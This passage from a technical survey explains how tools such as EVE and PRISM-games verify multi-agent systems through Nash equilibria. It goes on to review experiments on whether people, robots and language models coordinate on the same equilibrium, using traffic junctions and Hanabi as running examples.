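A run that remains after this process is the outcome of an equilibrium, because the other players can punish any loser who deviates. If the search fails for every set of winners, no equilibrium satisfies φ. For the universal check, EVE runs the same search with ¬φ in place of φ.

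The junction shows how the removal step works. Suppose each driver chooses once and wants only to cross first. Either driver can block the other by going, so the starting state is in both punishment regions. In the case where both drivers lose, EVE removes (Wait, Wait), because either driver could have crossed first by going. It keeps (Go, Go), the unrealistic equilibrium that these goals produced earlier, so the search for a violation of "no collision" finds the crash. The procedure doesn't require punishers to gain anything by punishing, so an equilibrium it finds may depend on an empty threat.

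For long-run average payoffs, Gutierrez and colleagues replace punishment regions with punishment values. A player's punishment value at a state is the highest average the player can secure from there if everyone else acts against them. The algorithm uses these values to choose a threshold for each player. It removes any move from which a player could switch to a state where their punishment value exceeds their threshold, then looks for a run that gives every player at least their threshold. In the earlier car-sharing game, Alice can always secure 1 by stopping. She receives 0 if nobody ever stops, so the algorithm rejects that run. This confirms that somebody stops in every Nash equilibrium.

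### Running times

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. One test used a gossip protocol, in which servers alternate between answering clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal is to exchange updates again and again. The existential check showed that the servers could not all exchange updates forever in any equilibrium. The universal check confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its clients. The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means the tool had not finished after two hours.

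| Servers | States | EVE: any equilibrium | EVE: some equilibrium | EVE: every equilibrium | PRALINE: every equilibrium | MCMAS: every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 28 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 549 | 3,273 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 36 | 26 | – | – |
| 6 | 64 | 17 | 634 | 336 | – | – |
| 7 | 128 | 203 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | 256 | 4,697 | – | – | – | – |

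Going from five servers to six made EVE's existential check 18 times slower and its universal check 13 times slower, so faster computers would add only a server or two. The number of states matters less than the number of players. A model of eight processes voting on access to shared data had only nine states, but the universal check still took 747 seconds. EVE could handle larger models with the two warehouse robots described earlier. On 7 × 7 grids with 21 obstacles, the models averaged 228 states and the search for a safe equilibrium took about 49 seconds.

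Translating the goals and the system description into one large game takes most of the running time, as the theory predicts. These tools can therefore analyse a model of a few road users at one junction, but not a model that represents every driver in a town separately. An engineer who wants to cover a town has to group drivers or analyse one encounter at a time, and then justify that simplification.

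### What the players can see and remember

The tools disagree in the cases mentioned earlier because they model strategies differently. In many tools, a player's next action depends only on the states visited so far, but in EVE it can also depend on the actions everyone took. This matters when players need to punish someone who deviates, because they have to know who it was. For example, if the model records only that somebody jumped the queue, the others may not know whom to block.

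*Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* explains how this can arise from a routine optimisation. Verification tools often merge identical parts of a model to save memory. The smaller model is bisimilar to the original, so it satisfies the same temporal-logic formulas. The paper gives a three-player game in which player 1 wants p to happen, player 2 wants q, and player 3 wants neither. When strategies depend only on states, the original game has an equilibrium but the merged one does not. The same problem affects subgame-perfect equilibria. The paper also describes three other ways to model strategies that avoid the problem.

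Gutierrez and colleagues confirmed the effect in practice. EVE found an equilibrium in the five-state merged game in under a second, while PRALINE and MCMAS found none. The results also differed on larger versions. With 50 states, EVE found an equilibrium after 656 seconds, while PRALINE reported after 790 seconds that there was none. On versions of the original game, MCMAS found equilibria with six and nine states but not with 12, because it searches only strategies without memory.

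Changing what the players can see and remember can turn a failed check into a vacuous guarantee, so anyone who reports a universal result needs to state these assumptions. For human users, the right assumptions depend on the people and the setting. Drivers at a junction can usually see which car moved, but people who use a shared online service often can't tell who overloaded it.

### PRISM-games and the best equilibrium

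PRISM-games is a verification tool for games with chance. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) presents version 3.0, which handles simultaneous moves and computes equilibria between two players or two coalitions. When a game has several equilibria, the tool looks for a social-welfare equilibrium, one with the highest total payoff. If the players want to minimize a quantity, such as energy use, it looks for the equilibrium with the lowest total. For example, an engineer can use it to check whether two robots have equilibrium strategies that keep their combined expected energy use below a limit.

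Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the choice with a stag hunt, in which cooperating yields a high payoff only if the others cooperate too. Two of the three hunters act as a coalition, which can also send just one member to help. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Coalition: neither helps | Coalition: one helps | Coalition: both help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: does not cooperate** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
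| **Player 1: cooperates** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria. If everyone cooperates, the payoffs are 6 and 9, a total of 15. If nobody does, they are 2 and 4, a total of 6. In the third, player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9 and both members of the coalition help with probability 1/3, which also gives expected payoffs of 2 and 4. The first is the social-welfare equilibrium because it has the highest total. The claim "the total payoff is at least 10" holds there but fails in the other two, so a verifier who quotes the figure of 15 has answered only the existential question of whether some equilibrium satisfies the claim. A safety claim depends on the lowest equilibrium total, which is 6 in this game.

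At the junction, both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 3 and the mixed one has about 0.3. An engineer who looks only at social-welfare equilibria would therefore conclude that the drivers never collide, and miss the equilibrium in which they collide 2.4% of the time. The total payoff also doesn't determine which driver goes first, because the two pure equilibria tie.

In a game with many steps, PRISM-games works backwards through the game, or repeats its calculation until the values settle. At each state it solves a small game using the values of the states that could follow, and those values come from the selected equilibria. The final figure therefore depends on the assumption that the players would coordinate on the best equilibrium at every later state, including states they reach by accident. Grouping people into coalitions adds the assumption that the members of each coalition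 never miscoordinate with each other.

The tool can also compute what a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, player 1 can guarantee 2 by not cooperating, and the coalition can guarantee 4 by not helping. These are much lower than 6 and 9, but they do not depend on anyone else being rational or on which equilibrium people choose.

For long-run average payoffs, finding the worst equilibrium is in the same complexity class as finding the best. Gutierrez and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some equilibrium that satisfies an LTL specification has a total payoff above a given threshold, and also to decide whether one has a total below it. With a GR(1) specification, both problems are NP-complete. A program can then narrow down the best or worst total by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the possible range and discarding half. If totals can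 lie between 0 and 100, seven tests find the worst total to within 1 point. An engineer who reports the best equilibrium could therefore also report the worst with about the same amount of computation.

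## Simulations and experiments on reaching the same equilibrium

An engineer who cites the best equilibrium of a game needs a reason to think people will reach it. To test this, experimenters have people, robots or language models play a game with several equilibria and record their choices.

### A group that settles on a poor equilibrium

In a classic laboratory game, group members each choose an effort level without communicating, and the lowest choice limits everyone's payoff. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports that groups often fail to reach the outcome that is best for everyone.

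*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a version with ten players, who each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Every common level of effort is an equilibrium, because a player who raises their effort by 1 loses 1 without raising the group's lowest effort, and a player who lowers it by 1 saves 1 but loses 2. All ten players prefer the equilibrium at 10, where each receives 10, to the one at 0, where each receives nothing. Yet according to the paper's summary of earlier experiments, people drift to an average effort of about 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

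High effort is risky because it earns more than low effort only if every other player also chooses high effort. Suppose a player thinks that each of the other nine will independently choose 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Choosing 10 then earns 20p⁹ − 10 on average, and choosing 0 earns nothing. The player should choose 10 only if p is at least 93%, whereas 50% would be enough with a single partner.

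Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the observed patterns to this uncertainty about what others will do and notes that traditional equilibrium refinements don't explain them. Economists still disagree about how typical the failure is, and some consider it the exception both in the laboratory and outside it.

Suppose ten operators each review part of an AI system's output, and the least careful review determines whether something dangerous gets through. The safety claim "everyone reviews carefully" could hold in an equilibrium that all ten prefer, but they might still gradually become less careful. The claim would pass the existential check and fail the universal check.

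### Choosing the same answer

People coordinate better when they think about each other, but they still often fail. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world". One group simply answered, a second could earn a bonus for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third could earn one for giving a different answer. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time when they had no reason to match, 31% when they were rewarded for matching and 4% when they were rewarded for differing. Even people from the same country usually failed to match when they tried. Matching is easier when there are fewer possible answers. For example, most people who have to match on heads or tails choose heads.

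The same study put these questions to 16 language models in November 2025.

| Pair | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models match better partly because they are similar, but they also adapted to the task. When asked for a positive number, they chose 1 about 6% of the time without an incentive and 79% of the time when they had to match.

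Similarity is a disadvantage at the junction, where the drivers need to choose different actions. Ballestero and colleagues show that two copies of a deterministic program always fail at such a task when given the same input. Two identical self-driving cars that reach a symmetrical junction at the same moment would therefore both go or both wait. To avoid this, the cars must randomise or use a difference between them, such as which one is on the right.

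These figures don't show how often a person and a model would agree, because the experiment paired people only with people and models only with models. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models two sets of questions that people had already answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but less well on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on cultural cues. The models tended to choose options that were central or came first in the list. More reasoning didn't help, but asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' coordination to the human level or above.

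Aharon and colleagues also had two models play a bargaining game against the recorded choices of university students. Each player says who should get each of several disks. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium, so a game with five disks has 32 equilibria. With ordinary instructions, the students averaged about 32 points with the larger model as their partner and 19 with the smaller one. The students' choices were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the model. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement, even if the users stay the same.

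Other work suggests that results from one game may not carry over to another. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people. It cites a finding that models do well in games of self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination, such as Battle of the Sexes. Like the drivers, the players in that game want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that models' choices also vary with the wording of the instructions and the information they have about their opponents.

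### Partners from separate training runs

AI developers often train agents for cooperative games by self-play, in which one program controls all the players and improves their strategies together. If training converges, it produces an equilibrium, but another run may produce a different one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. They would always receive 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

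Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds the tenth lever. It uses a list of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping any of the nine equal levers. During training, each agent has to do well with a partner whose strategy has been relabelled at random:

maximise E[ J(π₁, g(π₂)) ] over the strategies π₁ and π₂,

where J is the expected reward and g is a random relabelling. An agent that depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the third lever, does badly in this training because its partner's "third lever" keeps changing.

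Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The highest possible score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each training method, then paired each agent with its training partner and with the other 11. Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With other agents |
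|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows the most severe miscoordination. Each self-play agent coordinated very well with its own partner, so the claim "the team scores at least 20" would pass if a verifier tested only those partnerships. With unfamiliar partners, the agents' conventions clashed. For example, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and another understood the same hint as "play your second card".

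Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost early, by making too many mistakes, in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Other-play helped, but a 45% failure rate is still much too high to support a safety claim.

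A later benchmark confirms that other-play has limits and that a different method does better. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained simulated partners on more than 100,000 two-player games between people in an online Hanabi community with shared conventions. Other-play averaged 13.91 points with these partners and self-play 10.16. Off-belief learning, which also uses no human data, reached 21.04, close to the 22.76 that the simulated partners scored with each other. These scores cannot be compared directly with those of Hu and colleagues, because the benchmark gives no points for a game that ends early.

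The benchmark also tested whether an agent can use a convention described to it. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 5.43 points without the community's conventions and 9.91 with a description of them. In both cases it scored zero in at least half of its 100 games, so an agent may be given a rule and still fail to apply it. Because the simulated partners only imitate people, Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work.

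Other-play also requires designers to agree on a training method. Hu and colleagues ask which method independent designers should adopt if their agents will later meet, for example when several companies make self-driving cars. A regulator could require one method and check whether each company used it. This would support a safety claim about encounters between those cars, but not about encounters with human drivers, who have no training method to inspect.

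### Robots that infer which equilibrium people have chosen

A robot that can't count on a shared convention may be able to work out what people are doing and adjust to it. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) call this strategy alignment in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*. In their main example, a robot and two people cross an open space to reach separate goals. Each wants to arrive within ten seconds without colliding, while moving slowly and avoiding sharp turns and sudden changes of speed. The method looks for local equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy slightly, though a large change might help.

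With two players, the game has two kinds of local equilibrium, which differ in who passes first. As at the junction, whoever passes first does slightly better. With three players, there are eight kinds. In two of them, all three players curve around one another, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and everyone does best in these two. In the other six, the players pass one at a time, with one kind for each possible order.

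The robot chooses among the equilibria as follows:

1. It generates 50 random sets of starting strategies and uses a solver to turn each into an approximate local equilibrium.
2. Every tenth of a second, it compares people's positions with those that each equilibrium predicted, and gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well.
3. It merges duplicates and follows its own part in the equilibrium with the most weight.

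Peters and colleagues ran 100 simulations with this robot and 100 with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random at the start and kept to it. Inference lowered costs for the robot and both other players. The paper plots the cost distributions but doesn't state averages. In another test, where the robot only watched, inference improved its predictions of where the players would be midway through the crossing, when they resolve their conflicts.

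With five players, inference again lowered costs, and the robot benefited more than before because a randomly chosen equilibrium was less likely to match the other players'. But the average planning step took 3.2 seconds, too long for a robot that has to replan every tenth of a second. The three-player version ran in real time after the first step.

The people in these experiments were simulated. The software chose an equilibrium at random and generated both people's movements from it, so they agreed with each other from the start. Peters and colleagues justify this by saying that people exchange subtle cues that robots miss, and they leave a study with real people to future work. Their results show that a robot can join an existing agreement, but don't measure how often two strangers would have one.

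Even perfect inference would not support an existential guarantee, because the people choose the equilibrium and the robot follows. If only one of the eight equilibria is safe, the robot will follow people into any of the other seven. Inference fits better with the universal check because it helps the robot avoid miscoordination, which that check doesn't cover. A verifier could test the program against each equilibrium the solver finds. But the robot can't recognise an equilibrium that none of its starting strategies lead to, and it may follow the wrong one until people have moved enough to reveal their choice.

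### When people adapt to the robot too

Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea with human participants in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*. A program and a person each control a robot arm in a shared simulated workspace, and each arm has to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The program samples eight possible plans for each arm, including staying still, and finds the equilibria of the resulting game. It discards any equilibrium that is worse for both sides than another. To choose among the rest, it uses the social norm that the arm with the shortest clear path goes first, together with its estimate of whether the person tends to push ahead or give way.

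The inferring robot first faced simulated people who either gave way, pushed ahead or followed the norm. In 30 trials it had less than half as many collisions as the best comparison robot, excluding a defensive robot that was safer but much slower.

The result changed when six real people each played six games with each of three robots. The simulator stopped the arms whenever they were about to collide, and it did so most often with the inferring robot. The other two robots, one selfish and one defensive, caused few stops. In a separate pilot, pairs of people who acted naturally had the fewest.

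Bansal and colleagues suggest two explanations. People learned to work around the selfish and defensive robots, whose behaviour was largely fixed, and the number of stops fell with practice. With the inferring robot, stops became more frequent at first and then levelled off, perhaps because people found it hard to adapt to its changing behaviour. The robots could also act faster than the participants. Six people are too few for a significance test, so the study can't establish that inference made the robot more dangerous.

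Still, it shows how a simulation can miss a problem by leaving out people's learning. If a person and a robot both adjust to what the other just did, they may keep switching behaviour, like the two drivers who alternate between colliding and waiting. If the robot's behaviour is fixed, only the person adapts, which is the situation a system-fixed equilibrium describes. A verifier certifying an adaptive robot would therefore need to test it with people over many encounters or limit how often it may change its plan.

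### Explaining the plan to people

A robot can also tell people which equilibrium it intends to follow. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, recruited 49 people and analysed results from 43, excluding the rest because of technical errors. In one task, a person and a robot collected jewels from a maze, where each had to stand on a button to open a door for the other. In another, a person and two robots had to cross a space without colliding. Before the first game, one group saw the plan as a few captioned images, a second as a video that paused at the same key moments with captions, and a third as an ordinary video. A fourth group saw no explanation.

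In the maze, people who saw the images or the paused video finished the first game significantly faster than those who saw no explanation, but the ordinary video made no significant difference. In the crossing task, all three kinds of explanation helped. People then saw an explanation before each of several more games. They followed the suggested plan more often after images than after ordinary videos in the maze, but the form of the explanation made no significant difference in the crossing task.

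Finally, each person played with a new robot that chose a strategy at random and didn't explain it. People who had seen explanations earlier did not do significantly better in either task than people who hadn't. Pandya and colleagues think practice may have helped everyone adapt. The result doesn't support relying on an earlier explanation after the partner changes.

These results support communication more strongly than the simulations support inference, because real people took part and the explanation came before the choice. But the study measured speed, not safety. In the maze, the robot also inferred the person's plan from their first moves and adapted to it, so the explanation was not the only thing that helped. A verifier can certify that a system displays a message at the right time, and can test how many people understand and follow it.

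### How reliable a convention has to be

In the study by Pandya and colleagues, people who received no explanation tended to repeat whichever strategy their team had used first. A convention can begin this way, and it may start from a poor equilibrium as easily as a good one. Once a convention exists, an engineer can count how often people follow it.

The junction game shows how high that count has to be. Suppose a local rule gives driver 1 priority, and each driver independently reads it correctly with probability p and otherwise reverses it. They collide if driver 1 reads it correctly and driver 2 does not, which has probability p(1 − p). If p is 90%, they collide 9% of the time, nearly four times as often as in the mixed equilibrium, where they have no rule. If drivers know that misreadings are this common, following the rule is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose each driver thinks, before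 reading the rule, that they are equally likely to have priority. A driver who then reads the rule as giving them priority faces an 18% chance that the other will also claim it, because either may have misread the rule. Going is worthwhile only if that chance is at most 2/13, or about 15%, so this driver does better to wait. Acting on one's own reading is a best reply only if p is at least about 92%.

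To keep collisions below 5%, about 95% of drivers must read the rule correctly. To improve on the mixed equilibrium's collision rate of 2.4%, almost 98% must read it correctly. Established traffic rules may well reach this level among local drivers, but a new convention between people and machines might not.

If an engineer watches n independent encounters and sees no misreading, the true misreading rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of drivers misread the rule therefore takes about 300 encounters without an error. The experiments with Hanabi players and robot arms involved 20 and six people, respectively, so they can reveal a serious problem but are too small to show that failures are rare.

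Such observations can also go out of date. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents that receive corrupted information about one another, cites research on people in which random disturbances could shift a group from one equilibrium to another. A fleet of self-driving cars could be such a disturbance if the cars apply the local rule differently from human drivers. An engineer who relies on a convention would therefore have to keep measuring it after the cars arrive. The claim "no collision" would depend less on those measurements if the cars were programmed to brake when another driver wrongly claims priority.
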